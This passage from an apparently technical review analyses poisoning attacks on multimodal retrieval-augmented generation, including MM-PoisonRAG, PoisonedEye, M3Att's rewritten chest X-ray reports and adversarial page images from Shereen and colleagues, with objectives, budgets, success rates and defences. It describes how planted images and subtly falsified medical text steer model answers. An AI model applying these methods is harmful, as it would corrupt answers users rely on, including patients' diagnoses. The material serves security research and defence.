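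WebQA's questions also make the attack harder. Chen and colleagues report that 44% of its image questions need more than one source. One asks which of two carvings in Mexico is better maintained. A planted pair can misrepresent one carving, but the generator may still have a genuine picture of the other, and the false picture has to change the comparison's result. Each of MultimodalQA's image questions depends on a single picture, so replacing that picture is usually enough.

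A genuine entry in second place isn't always useful, however. Before any attack, CLIP's top two contained only 57.1% of the images that WebQA questions needed. A tuned reranker raised this to about 80%, so good reranking on WebQA could hurt the attacker both by demoting the planted pair and by finding the right picture to put beside whatever remains.

### The global attack and its three terms

The global attack is meant to stop the system from giving useful answers to any question, rather than make it give a chosen false answer. The attacker no longer needs a new picture and caption for each question, but a single picture must now score well for unrelated questions. CLIP's modality gap makes such a picture possible.

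GPA-Rt optimises for retrieval only. It takes a set of questions $q_1, \dots, q_d$ and adjusts the picture $I$ to raise the sum of its similarities to all of them:

$$J_{\text{Rt}} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \cos\big(f_I(I),\, f_T(q_i)\big).$$

GPA-RtRrGen adds a term for each of the other two models. With $t$ for the planted caption, $X_i$ for the other material in the context and $o$ for a fixed useless reply (an apology), the terms are

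$$J_{\text{Rr}} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \log P_{\text{Rr}}\big(\text{Yes} \mid q_i, I, t\big), \qquad J_{\text{Gen}} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \log P_{\text{Gen}}\big(o \mid q_i, I, t, X_i\big),$$

and the attacker maximises the weighted sum

$$J = \lambda_1 J_{\text{Rt}} + \lambda_2 J_{\text{Rr}} + (1 - \lambda_1 - \lambda_2)\, J_{\text{Gen}}.$$

The retriever term favours a picture that CLIP places close to the questions. The reranker term favours one that the reranker rates as relevant, even to unrelated questions. The generator term favours one that makes the generator output an apology. Because $X_i$ is in the formula, the picture is optimised to do this with other entries present. The local attack is never optimised with other entries present, and their presence weakens it on WebQA.

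The retriever-only attack corresponds to $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0$. An early version of the paper states that setting both weights to zero recovers this attack, but in the formula that leaves only the generator term. The result would be a picture that disrupts the generator but isn't optimized to be retrieved.

The weights are also hard to read as measures of importance. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, while a log-probability has no lower limit, so the log-probability of an unlikely apology can dominate the sum even with a small weight. The retriever term keeps rewarding similarity after the picture ranks first, so some of the pixel changes may extend its lead unnecessarily instead of helping with the other two models.

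### Five entries or one

In Ha and colleagues' strongest global result, planting one entry cut accuracy to 0%. A generator that always apologises gets every question wrong because an apology contains no answer. This is easier to achieve than a chosen false answer to each question, since the target reply never changes. It is also much easier to notice, because users would complain within minutes, whereas one wrong answer about a chair's colour might go unnoticed for months.

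Crafting that single entry requires the parameters of all three models. GPA-Rt requires only the retriever's, but it plants five entries. The reranker receives five candidates, so if all five planted entries outrank the genuine pictures, it can only keep planted ones. The attacker then doesn't need to optimise anything against the reranker.

GPA-Rt can't choose the reply. The generator receives irrelevant material and may still answer from what it learned in training. In Chen and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-v1.5-13B answered 42.6% of MultimodalQA questions correctly with no retrieval and 79.6% with their full system. Without the evidence, a system like this would therefore lose nearly half of its correct answers, and irrelevant images could reduce accuracy further. RagVL can reject every candidate whose probability of "Yes" is below 0.5. This threshold might keep the five planted images out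 of the context, but it couldn't restore the genuine ones they displaced in the search.

Five entries optimised for the same questions are also likely to have similar embeddings. If a duplicate filter removed four of them, the reranker would score the remaining one alongside four genuine candidates, and it would not have been optimised for reranking. GPA-RtRrGen starts with one poisoned entry among genuine candidates, and its reranker term optimises that entry for reranking.

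The three-part attack nearly fails on MultimodalQA when the reranker and the generator are different models. When one model does both jobs, the reranker and generator terms involve the same parameters, and a picture that disrupts that model's vision can probably serve both. With two models, a single picture has to exploit both and also stay close to the questions in CLIP's space. Using separate models for reranking and answering may therefore give an operator some protection, even from an attacker who knows every parameter. GPA-Rt is less exposed to this problem because its five entries leave the reranker no genuine entry to choose, whichever model it is.

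## Attacking questions the attacker has not seen (PoisonedEye and M3Att)

The attacker in MM-PoisonRAG must know the wording of the targeted question, and the attacker in Poisoned-MRAG must also have the user's photograph. Often an attacker will know much less, perhaps only that people will ask about a certain kind of building, or that a hospital's system stores chest X-rays. The planted image then has to score well in retrieval for questions the attacker has not seen, and the text beside it has to mislead the model whatever the user asks.

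### One image for many questions

Suppose the attacker has $n$ sample questions with embeddings $q_1, \dots, q_n$ and wants to choose the planted image's embedding $v$. If all these vectors have length 1, the image's average similarity to the questions is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v \cdot q_i = v \cdot m, \qquad m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i.$$

This is largest when $v$ points in the same direction as the mean $m$, where it equals the length of $m$. The attacker can therefore target many questions at once by running projected gradient descent as before, with the centre of the cluster as the target. The retriever-only global attack in MM-PoisonRAG maximises the same quantity with all the questions in a single cluster.

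A high average doesn't guarantee that the image wins every question. Suppose there are three questions in two dimensions, and the best genuine entry for each scores 0.90. The search keeps one entry, so the planted image has to lie within about 26° of a question to win it.

| Cluster | Question embeddings | Scores of an image at the mean | Questions won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight (10° apart) | (0.985, 0.174), (1, 0), (0.985, −0.174) | 0.985, 1, 0.985 | 3 |
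| Wide (50° apart) | (0.643, 0.766), (1, 0), (0.643, −0.766) | 0.643, 1, 0.643 | 1 |

In the wide cluster, the outer questions are 100° apart, so no single image can be within 26° of both. The image does better at (0.906, 0.423), halfway between two of the questions, than at the mean. Its scores there are 0.906, 0.906 and 0.259, so the average drops from 0.76 to 0.69, but it wins two questions instead of one. A second image could win the third, which is why an attacker would aim images at several cluster centres, as in Spa-VLM.

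Whether a poisoned image wins retrieval depends as much on how well the genuine entries score as on how spread out the questions are. If the best genuine entry scored 0.99 instead of 0.90, an image at the centre of the tight cluster would win retrieval only for the middle question.

When the search compares typed questions with pictures, a malicious image can outrank genuine matches more easily because they typically score only about 0.3. The average similarity of 0.51 between CLIP's text embeddings, given earlier, implies that their mean has a length of about $\sqrt{0.51} \approx 0.71$. An image embedded in the direction of that mean would score about 0.71 on average for questions on all sorts of subjects. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024), an image optimised on 100 random captions ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test captions. The top natural "hub", an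 ordinary image that happens to match many queries, ranked first for 102. The universal attack of Shereen and colleagues similarly uses one page image for all questions.

The attack is harder when the retriever compares photographs with photographs. The same calculation with CLIP's image similarity of 0.47 gives an average score of about 0.69, but a genuine photograph of the same kind of thing will probably score higher. The attacker would then need narrower clusters and more images.

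### From one query to a class (PoisonedEye)

*PoisonedEye* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2025) attacks systems in which the user submits a photograph with a question. In the basic attack, the attacker knows the query and plants a single image-text pair designed to be retrieved and to change the generated answer. A second version targets a whole class of queries.

According to Ju and colleagues, the image gets the pair retrieved, and the text supplies false knowledge or an instruction that changes the model's behaviour. The text also affects the ranking because the search uses fused embeddings.

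To attack a whole class of queries instead of one, the attacker needs a target that they all share. In their own category-shared attack, Ju and colleagues take the mean $m$ of the fused query embeddings and normalise it to $m / \|m\|$. Like Spa-VLM's cluster centres, this point is a guess at where a new query will fall, but it reflects the usual questions as well as the photographs.

The text is harder to generalise. If the attacker knows that the user will ask who designed a bridge, the text can name the wrong engineer. To work against the whole class of bridge questions, it would also have to mislead users who ask about a bridge's height, its age or the river under it. The attacker can write a text that prompts a refusal to any of these questions, but this doesn't let the attacker choose a false answer. A specific falsehood about bridges would affect only the questions it is relevant to.

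Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found PoisonedEye highly effective across several query datasets, retrievers and generators. An experiment by Ju and colleagues shows how much this type of attack depends on its text. They planted copies of the query image, or closely related images, in a knowledge base that generates its own captions. With accurate captions in place of the malicious text, the attack succeeded on only 2.3% of the questions they counted.

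### Using the distribution of medical images (M3Att)

*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents M3Att, which needs no list of target questions. In the systems it attacks, the user submits a medical image, the search finds the most similar stored images, and the generator receives those images with their reports. As in Spa-VLM, the search ignores text, so rewriting a report doesn't change its rank.

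Medical images such as chest X-rays look much alike, so any query has many genuine images close to it in embedding space, and a planted image has to be even closer to outrank them. But this similarity also makes new queries predictable, because they fall into a limited number of dense groups, determined by factors such as the anatomical view and the disease. The attacker can aim at the centre of each group.

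The attacker starts with a sample of images from the same distribution as the knowledge base. Yang, Zheng and colleagues argue that an attacker could collect this sample by querying the system and recording what it retrieves. The attacker embeds the images with an image encoder and divides them into 40 groups with K-means clustering. The target $\mu_c$ for each group $c$ is the average embedding of the 50 images nearest the group's centre.

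Next, the attacker searches a separate pool of medical images for those already close to $\mu_c$. The attacker runs ten trial steps of projected gradient descent on each of the best few, then runs the full 500 steps on the one that makes the most progress, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The finished image still looks like an ordinary scan of the right kind. The attack works with or without the retriever's gradients.

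The attacker plants one image per group, 40 in all, making up less than 1% of the knowledge base. On IU-XRay, a set of chest X-rays with reports, with CLIP as the retriever, a planted image ranked first for 32.6% of queries and reached the top five for 75.9%. Each image ranked first for only about 0.8% of queries on average, compared with 84% for the single adversarial hub. When the attacker planted more entries, raising the poisoning rate to 8%, a planted image reached the top five for nearly 100% of queries.

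Yang, Zheng and colleagues took these unseen queries from the test part of each dataset and the knowledge base from the training part, so the queries resembled the data in the knowledge base. An attacker who has to estimate the groups from another hospital's scans, made on different machines and for different patients, might place the centres less accurately.

### Errors that a medical model will accept

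A blatant falsehood is a poor choice for the text, because a model with medical knowledge may notice that it conflicts with the image and ignore it. M3Att instead changes points on which a competent reader could plausibly have reached another conclusion. GPT-5 rewrites the genuine report in three ways:

- It shifts severity, so that an urgent finding becomes a mild one or a normal finding becomes suspicious.
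- It replaces the diagnosis with another that looks similar on the scan and is about as common, such as pulmonary oedema in place of viral pneumonia.
- It changes the recommendation, for instance by postponing a follow-up or by adding a warning that cancer cannot be excluded.

The rewritten report keeps its style and remains consistent from findings to conclusion. Two doctoral students in medicine tried to pick out the rewritten reports in a pool of 200. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned reports found with the share of flagged reports that were poisoned, was 0.49 when the pool contained 20 poisoned reports and 0.09 when it contained two. The score fell partly because false alarms lower it more when there are fewer poisoned reports to find. An annotator who found one of the two but also flagged 20 genuine reports would score 0.09, so the low score reflects false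 alarms as well as missed reports. With a score that low, a hospital relying on manual checks would have to re-examine many genuine reports for each poisoned one it caught.

Automatic filters did little better. Removing unusual or suspiciously dense groups of images lowered first-place retrieval only from 32.6% to 30.9%, which is expected when the planted images sit where genuine ones are most common. Checking whether image and text agree reduced top-five retrieval the most, from 75.9% to 57.9%. That 18-point drop is substantial, although Yang, Zheng and colleagues describe retrieval as largely unchanged across their filters. Perturbing an image toward an image target can weaken its match with the report, and the rewriting may weaken it further.

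### Effects on diagnosis and report writing

The experiments cover three retrievers (CLIP, SigLIP and BGE-VL) and five generators (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the medical model LLaVA-Med). The generators answer questions and write reports about chest X-rays from IU-XRay and the larger MIMIC-CXR, and they classify images of tissue samples from CRC100k, MHIST and PCam. The generator receives only one retrieved entry.

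For questions and classification, Yang, Zheng and colleagues rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0% and perfect answers score 100%. On a yes/no question, a score of 50% therefore means that 75% of answers were right. For reports, several language models judge factual consistency. GPT-5 scored as follows, in per cent:

| Task | No retrieval | Clean retrieval, average over retrievers | Poisoned system with CLIP | Only queries that retrieved a poisoned entry |
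|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions, IU-XRay | 88.3 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 87.4 |
| Yes/no questions, MIMIC-CXR | 61.3 | 73.2 | 63.5 | 50.0 |
| Multiple choice, IU-XRay | 84.4 | 94.2 | 84.3 | 76.3 |
| Multiple choice, MIMIC-CXR | 74.7 | 81.2 | 70.3 | 44.4 |
| Report consistency, IU-XRay | 61.1 | 84.9 | 76.9 | 69.4 |
| Report consistency, MIMIC-CXR | 33.3 | 45.2 | 39.0 | 27.8 |
| Tissue classification, MHIST | 31.4 | 69.2 | 48.9 | 30.0 |

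Across all models and tasks, the attack reduced performance by an average of 8.78%. Retrieval seems to be the main limit. For IU-XRay's yes/no questions, combining the clean score for the 67.4% of queries that avoided a poisoned entry with the lower score for the 32.6% that didn't gives

$$0.674 \times 93.9 + 0.326 \times 87.4 \approx 91.8,$$

very close to the 92.0 that the poisoned system scored. Some caution is needed, because the clean figures are averages over retrievers and the attacked figure is for CLIP alone.

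The last column is more informative when compared with the first. A model that has merely lost its genuine evidence should score about as well as it does without retrieval, while one that relies on false evidence should score worse. On IU-XRay's yes/no questions, GPT-5 scored 87.4% with a poisoned entry and 88.3% without retrieval, so the attack did little more than cancel the benefit of retrieval. On MIMIC-CXR's multiple-choice questions, its score fell 30 points below the no-retrieval level, so the false report evidently changed its answers, unless the queries that retrieved a poisoned entry were also much harder than the rest.

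In report writing, even a poisoned entry can give better results than no retrieval. GPT-4o's factual consistency on IU-XRay was 8.3% without retrieval, 74.4% with clean retrieval and 55.6% when it received a poisoned report. A rewritten report still contains many statements that are true of most patients, and it shows the model what a report should look like. The scores may understate the danger, because changing "acute" to "chronic" affects only one statement among many but could delay an operation.

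Both parts of the attack are necessary. Performance recovered when Yang, Zheng and colleagues replaced the optimised image with the nearest natural one, and also when they kept the optimised image but restored its original report. The second result makes sense because even a clean system gives the model another patient's report, so an unaltered report on a similar scan is close to what the model would have received anyway.

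### Why the baseline is an attack on text

Most earlier multimodal attacks optimise their entries for known queries, so Yang, Zheng and colleagues couldn't run them under M3Att's assumptions. The closest match they found was LIAR, an attack on text-only RAG introduced in *Glue pizza and eat rocks* (2024).

LIAR's attacker has the retriever's parameters but doesn't know the users' questions, the contents of the target knowledge base or the generator's parameters. The attacker uses documents from a similar collection in place of the questions, clusters their embeddings and makes one planted document for each cluster. In one part of the planted document, the attacker swaps one token at a time to raise the document's average similarity to the cluster. Another part carries the outcome the attacker wants, and a third makes the generator more likely to produce it. The attacker optimises the third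 part against several available language models, hoping it will also work on an unknown one.

LIAR follows the same plan as M3Att but uses text instead of an image to win retrieval. It was designed for text-to-text retrieval, whereas a medical query is an image, so Yang, Zheng and colleagues switched it to image-to-text retrieval. They also replaced its token swaps with a "soft prompt", 60 vectors that can be adjusted continuously towards a cluster centre, and then converted the vectors back into tokens. The conversion can lose some of the similarity gained by the optimisation, and the search method now differs from M3Att's. M3Att may therefore lead in the full system partly because the adaptation weakened LIAR.

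The queries that retrieved a poisoned entry give a better comparison of the two texts. On IU-XRay's yes/no questions, GPT-5 scored 97.8% with LIAR's entry and 87.4% with M3Att's, so the plausible medical wording did more harm. For report writing on the same dataset, the scores were much closer, at 72.6% with LIAR's entry and 69.4% with M3Att's. LIAR's text did almost as much damage there even though it wasn't written as a credible radiology report, which suggests that much of the loss came from the absence of the genuine report.

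### What breadth costs

M3Att's attacker can make the system less reliable, but can't count on it to give a particular patient a particular wrong diagnosis. The same planted report can be retrieved for any patient whose scan falls near its image, and the attacker can't choose which patients those are. A report that plays down a finding may cause a missed diagnosis in one patient but be accurate for another.

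The results don't quantify this loss. They show how far accuracy and report quality fall, but not how often the generator repeats the planted claim, and they don't compare M3Att with a version aimed at known queries. An attacker could lose precision even while accuracy falls sharply, because the errors need not be the ones the text was meant to cause.

Ju and colleagues compare narrow and broad attacks, reporting average success rates of 77.6% for fixed queries and 51.6% for shared categories. They count any wrong answer as a success, so the gap combines weaker retrieval with weaker effects on the answer and doesn't measure the attacker's control over what the answer says.

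## One image trained for both retrieval and the answer (One Pic)

In most of the attacks so far, the attacker could put the false claim in text beside the image. That isn't possible when the knowledge base consists of page images, because the retriever and the generator both work from the same picture. If the attacker changes pixels to bring the page's embedding closer to a question's, the generator receives those changes too, and changes meant for the generator also move the embedding.

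Shereen and colleagues test an attack that prints a false answer visibly on a page, but their main attack is hidden entirely in a perturbation of at most 8/255 added to an ordinary page. They posted the first version of the paper in April 2025 and published the final one in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. The final version averages results over five starting pages, whereas an earlier version used only one, and this changes one of the most striking results.

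### The joint loss

Write $I'$ for the planted page, $Q^+$ for the target questions and $Q^-$ for questions the attacker wants to leave alone. The attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_R\,\mathcal{L}_R + \lambda_G\,\mathcal{L}_G,$$

where the $\lambda$'s are fixed weights. Leaving aside how the sums are scaled, the retrieval part is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = \sum_{q \in Q^+} \big(1 - s(q, I')\big) + \sum_{q \in Q^-} s(q, I').$$

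The first sum falls as the page moves towards the target questions, and the second falls as the page moves away from the others. Without the second sum, a page planted for a question about one company's water use might be retrieved for every question about that company, and someone would soon notice it. In the universal attack every question is a target, so the second sum disappears.

The generation part is

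$$\mathcal{L}_G = \sum_{q \in Q^+} \text{CE}\big(G(q, C_q),\, a^*_q\big).$$

$C_q$ is the set of pages in the context, including the planted one, and $a^*_q$ is the reply the attacker wants. The cross-entropy, CE, is higher when the generator assigns lower probability to the tokens of that reply. If each token has a probability of 0.5, the loss per token is 0.69. At 0.99 it is 0.01, so this term is close to zero once the attack on the generator works.

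At each step, the attacker runs both models on a batch of eight questions and computes the gradient of each loss with respect to the image's pixels. The attacker adds the two gradients, weighting retrieval by 2 and generation by 1, then uses the sum to update the pixels and clips them to the budget. With 80 training questions, 500 steps use each question about 50 times. The attacker needs white-box access to both models.

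### Universal attack

Shereen and colleagues used two sets of questions from ViDoRe, a benchmark for page retrieval. The AI set has 100 questions about artificial intelligence and 1,000 pages, with exactly one relevant page per question. The ESG set has 52 questions and 1,538 pages from restaurant companies' reports on environmental, social and governance matters. The attacker optimised the page on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, so the AI set had only 20 test questions and the ESG set about ten. The target reply was a one-line refusal to answer.

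On the AI set, the page planted to attack CLIP-L, a large version of CLIP, ranked first for every test question, and both generators in the first version of the paper, SmolVLM and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, always gave the refusal word for word. The page used against ColPali never ranked first, but when the experimenters gave it directly to the generators, SmolVLM produced the exact refusal for 90% of questions and Qwen for all of them. The attack on GME also failed at retrieval but succeeded in steering the answers when the page was supplied directly.

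The final version's results on the ESG set show the pattern in more detail. The ranges cover InternVL3-2B and the two generators above. The last column is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the actual and intended replies, so 1 means a match and a value near 0 means an unrelated reply.

| Retriever | Relevant page first, before the attack | Planted page first | Planted page in top five | Similarity to the refusal, planted page supplied |
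|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L | 13% | 71–73% | 96–98% | 1.00 |
| ColPali | 48% | 4–5% | 5–7% | 0.68–0.99 |
| GME | 46% | 0% | 9–13% | 0.98–1.00 |

The attack's success against CLIP is less alarming given CLIP's poor retrieval, shown in the first column. CLIP was trained on photographs with short captions, and here it ranked a relevant page first for only about one question in eight. On the AI set, it did so for 21% of questions, compared with 66% for ColPali. An operator who tested the system before releasing it would have a strong reason to choose another retriever anyway. CLIP was also easier to attack because it seldom scored the right page well above the others.

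### Why ColPali and GME resisted

Shereen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the modality gap. In their two-dimensional map of CLIP embeddings, the questions form a separate cluster, and an attacker can move a planted page into it. On the ColPali and GME maps, questions and pages are mixed, and each question is usually near its own page. No single point is close to every question, and a planted page moved towards one question still has to outrank the genuine page already beside it.

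Maps like these can distort distances because they reduce embeddings from hundreds of dimensions to two. The final version of the paper dropped Jina-CLIP-v2, a retriever that might have tested the explanation more directly. It is a descendant of CLIP whose developers added training on pairs of texts to reduce the modality gap. In the first version of the paper, the universal page ranked first under Jina for 75% of AI questions and 100% of ESG questions. This is only weak evidence that closing the gap doesn't help, because even before the attack Jina had not ranked a relevant page first for any question in either set.

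The second part of the explanation concerns ColPali's scoring rule. ColPali cuts a page into a 32 by 32 grid and keeps one embedding of 128 numbers for each of the 1,024 patches, as *Spatially-Grounded Document Retrieval via Patch-to-Region Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes. It also keeps one embedding per token of the question. With $E_q^i$ for the question's token embeddings and $E_I^j$ for the page's patch embeddings, the score is

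$$\text{MaxSim}(q, I) = \sum_i \max_j\; E_q^i \cdot E_I^j.$$

Suppose a question has two tokens, embedded at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a genuine page has four patches at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The retriever adds up each token's best match among the patches. Both tokens match a patch exactly, so the genuine page scores 2. A planted page with all four patches between the two tokens, at (0.71, 0.71), scores 1.42 and ranks lower. If the retriever averaged over the patches instead, the genuine page would score 0, because its other patches cancel the good matches, and the planted page would rank first with 1.42.

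The attacker can avoid this compromise because different patches could match different words, and 1,024 patches are enough to cover many words. But taking the maximum makes such a page harder to find by gradient descent, because for each token, only the patch that already matches best receives a gradient.

Shereen and colleagues tested the effect of ColPali's scoring rule, which takes a maximum over patches, by replacing it and repeating the universal attack. With the original rule, the planted page never ranked first. It ranked first for 25% of questions when the rule averaged over patches, and for 5% when it compared a single averaged embedding for the question with one for the page. With a softened maximum, the figure was 15% or 5%, depending on whether the model received a text prompt along with the page. If these figures come from the 20 test questions of the AI set, 5% is one question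 and 25% is five. They also don't measure how well each new rule ranked the genuine pages. ColPali's developers trained it for the maximum, so a different rule might match genuine pages to questions less accurately, and that alone would make it easier for the planted page to rank first.

The scoring rule can't be the whole explanation. GME represents a page as a single vector, as CLIP does, yet it resisted the universal attack just as well as ColPali did. Even under the replacement rule most favourable to the attacker, ColPali was far less vulnerable than CLIP.

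Shereen and colleagues also saw no improvement against ColPali when they raised the perturbation budget to 128/255, half the full range, and tripled the number of steps to 1,500. With CLIP-L and SmolVLM, 8/255 was enough to meet both conditions almost perfectly. The difficulty of meeting both conditions within a small budget therefore doesn't seem to explain why the universal attack on ColPali fails.

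### Attacking one question

If no page can be close to every question, an attacker can target fewer questions. In the simplest targeted attack, the page must rank first for one known question and make the generator give one false answer, which GPT-4o wrote in advance. With a single starting page, this attack worked for every combination of retriever and generator, and the planted page never ranked first for non-target questions.

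The averages in the final version are less uniform. On the ESG set, the planted page still always ranked first for its question, but its effect on the answer depended heavily on the retriever:

| Retriever | Planted page first | InternVL3-2B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | SmolVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L | 100% | 0.79 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| ColPali | 100% | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| GME | 100% | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

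The last three columns give the similarity between each generator's answer and the false answer when the generator receives the planted page and the question directly, without the retriever. SmolVLM's answers are much closer to the false answer when the page was optimised against GME than when it was optimised against ColPali, and this difference must come from how the optimisation changed the pixels. Pages optimised against ColPali score lowest with all three generators, so the difference is less likely to be luck.

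On the same data, the universal attack on ColPali had the opposite result. Retrieval nearly always failed, but similarity to the intended reply was 0.97 or more with two of the three generators. A refusal may be easier to produce than a specific false answer. But the CLIP and GME pages made SmolVLM give the false answer almost every time, so that answer can't have been very hard to produce.

Some attacks also succeeded completely despite the low averages. With ColPali and SmolVLM, the mean similarity to the false answer was 0.42 and the best was 1.00. If each reply either matched the false answer or was unrelated to it, about two of the five starting pages worked. The same page can therefore be retrieved by ColPali and make SmolVLM give the false answer, though the optimisation often doesn't find such a page.

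### Five questions, one reply

The next attack uses one page against a cluster of five similar questions and asks for the same reply to all of them. It sits between the single-question attack and the universal one. With SmolVLM as the generator, CLIP-L again gave complete success in the earlier version. The other two retrievers gave these results:

| Retriever | One starting page: planted page first | One starting page: similarity | Five starting pages: planted page first | Five starting pages: similarity |
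|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColPali | 100% | 0.098 | 20% | 0.29 |
| GME | 60% | 1.000 | 20% | 0.93 |

The single-page results look like a trade-off between retrieval and control of the reply. Under ColPali, the page ranked first for all five questions but had practically no effect on the replies. For comparison, replies to questions outside the cluster had a similarity of 0.005 to the target. Under GME, the page missed two questions but steered the replies perfectly. Both cases used the same generator, SmolVLM, so it can't simply have been immune to the attack.

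Average retrieval is 20% for both ColPali and GME, so ColPali's perfect retrieval was specific to that starting page. The gap in steering remains, at 0.29 for ColPali against 0.93 for GME. The combined results are good evidence that optimising against ColPali leaves a page worse at changing the answer, but much weaker evidence that the page reliably gains retrieval in exchange.

Shereen and colleagues attribute the result to the optimisation failing to balance its two goals. The scale of the retrieval scores may be one cause. CLIP's similarity score can't exceed 1, whereas ColPali's adds up one match per token, so a question of 15 tokens can score up to 15. If the loss uses that raw score with the same weight, $\lambda_R = 2$, retrieval counts for far more against ColPali than against CLIP or GME, and the generator term has less influence on each pixel change. A smaller $\lambda_R$ might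 then recover much of the lost control over the answer. In the universal attack, the retrieval gradients from different questions would partly cancel, which may be why the generator term did better there.

No experiment in the paper varies the weights or removes one of the losses, so the results can't separate a poor setting from two goals that really are hard to combine. (The later discussion of conflicting goals takes up how the two gradients can oppose each other.)

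An earlier version also tested two questions with a different false answer for each. Under ColPali, the page ranked first for both questions, and the replies had a similarity score of 0.527. Under GME, it ranked first for only one question, with a reply similarity of 1.000. Replies to other questions scored about 0.26 in this test, so 0.527 is a partial effect at best. It could mean that one reply matched its false answer and the other did not.

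### Pursuing one goal at a time

*Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks* (Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues, 2025) optimised page images for retrieval alone, which is the closest available substitute for dropping the generation loss. The knowledge base held about 1.2 million screenshots of Wikipedia pages. Each test used a group of ten similar questions and started from one of the 100 pages that had ranked lowest across all the test questions.

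Zhuang and colleagues' attack put the planted page first for all ten questions in each of 3,000 attempts per retriever, against both ColPali and DSE, a page retriever that keeps one vector per page. The joint attack averaged 20% against ColPali, even with half as many questions and a tiny fraction of the competing pages. The generation loss may make retrieval harder, but the pixel limits also differ a great deal. Zhuang and colleagues ran 3,000 steps and let pixels take any valid value, which visibly damaged the page.

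They also tested gentler changes. The planted page still reached the top five for every target question when each step changed only the 0.5% to 1% of pixel values that mattered most, or when all the changes stayed inside a border covering 3% of the page. Neither restriction limits how much a pixel's value can change, so neither is equivalent to 8/255. The border leaves the printed page intact, though slightly smaller. This could restore some separation between the two tasks, with the border used for retrieval and the readable text for the answer, but the experiment had no generator to test this.

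Their results for questions the attacker hasn't seen are relevant to the universal attack. One page optimised on about 30,000 training questions ranked first under ColPali for 10.3% of 3,610 new questions and reached the top ten for 26.4%. Under DSE, the figures were 11.8% and 41.9%. So a universal page can work against ColPali, but it ranks first for only about one question in ten, even when the attacker ignores the generator and the page's appearance.

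Zhuang and colleagues also planted their Wikipedia-trained page in the ViDoRe benchmark. On what appears to be the same AI set, it reached ColPali's top five for 12% of questions. The joint universal page did so for 4% to 8% in a test with reworded questions. These figures are close given the small test sets, even though Zhuang and colleagues trained their page without a generation loss. Most of the difficulty of a universal attack on ColPali therefore seems to be in retrieval.

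The comparison reversed for the ten known questions, where ColPali needed smaller changes than DSE. This fits ColPali's scoring rule, because a handful of similar questions contains few distinct words, and a page with 1,024 patches can give each word a good match. Thousands of unrelated questions contain too many words for one page to match.

*Counterfeit Answers* (2025) studies attacks on the answer alone, in systems that are given a document page directly instead of retrieving it. Perturbations too small to notice often produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer, and one perturbed page could cause wrong answers to several questions. The low similarity for five questions under ColPali therefore doesn't reflect a general limit on how many questions one page can corrupt.

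### Pages drawn by an image generator

Shereen and colleagues also tried an attack that uses no gradients. In the final version, the attacker describes the system, the target question and the false answer to a commercial model, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asks it to draw an image. There is no perturbation budget because the attacker isn't disguising an existing page, so the image can show anything, including readable text.

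In the examples Shereen and colleagues print for one question, the drawn page ranked first under GME, and the similarity of SmolVLM's reply to the false answer was 0.87 for the GPT-5 image and 0.70 for the Gemini image. These are chosen successes, so the fuller results for two questions with two false answers are a better guide. In those results, GPT-5's images ranked first for half of the target questions under ColPali and GME and for 40% under CLIP. Under ColPali, they always reached the top five. Replies to the target questions had a similarity to the false answers of between 0.71 and 0.85, depending on the retriever and generator, compared with about 0.3 for replies to other questions.

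With SmolVLM and ColPali, that average was 0.81, well above the 0.527 that the gradient attack had reached in the same kind of test, but the drawn page won retrieval less often. Its advantage in steering the answer makes sense if the page prints a plausible passage on the right subject. The same words would then bring the page closer to the question and give the generator something false to repeat, as a false passage does in text-only RAG.

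This works only when a false statement can answer the question. An earlier version used GPT's images for the five-question task, with one reply for the whole cluster. The images ranked first for 20% to 40% of the questions but had no measurable effect on the replies, with similarities between −0.02 and 0.00. The universal version also failed, unsurprisingly, since no readable page is relevant to every question.

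### Defences as further objectives

A simple defence is to retrieve more pages, so that genuine ones appear beside the planted page. In the final version's tests with CLIP-L, a universal page optimised for a one-page context averaged 0.93 similarity to the refusal when the system retrieved one page, but −0.02 when it retrieved five. The targeted attack's score fell from 1.00 to −0.05.

The attacker can respond by changing $C_q$ in the generation loss, so that the planted page has to work among four others while the optimisation is running. An earlier version reported that this adaptive attack worked almost perfectly with CLIP-L and SmolVLM. The targeted page had a similarity of 1.00 to the false answer whether the system retrieved one page or five, and the universal page gave the exact refusal for 95% of questions with one page and for all of them with five. The averages in the final version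 are lower:

| Attack on CLIP-L | Optimised for | Similarity with one page retrieved | Similarity with five pages retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | One page | 0.93 | −0.02 |
| Universal | Five pages | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Targeted | One page | 1.00 | −0.05 |
| Targeted | Five pages | 0.79 | 0.57 |

The best results with five pages were still 1.00 for both attacks. Retrieving more pages therefore doesn't guarantee safety, but it roughly halves the average effect of an attacker who knows about it and stops one who doesn't. Optimising for a five-page context weakened the attack much more against ColPali. Universal pages optimised this way had an average similarity of only 0.13 even when the generator received no other page, down from 0.99 for those optimised for one page.

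A second defence uses a vision-language model to check whether the retrieved image is relevant to the question, whether the answer is faithful to the image, and whether the answer is relevant to the question. Qwen and InternVL3 rejected nearly all the attacks on all three checks. SmolVLM judged images poorly, accepting the universal page as relevant 49% of the time, but it accepted the refusal as a relevant answer only 5% of the time.

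These rejection rates would be more informative if compared with the rates for genuine pages. CLIP usually retrieves the wrong page even without an attack, so an accurate judge should also reject most of the genuine pages it retrieves. An operator who used the judge to block answers would then leave many ordinary queries unanswered.

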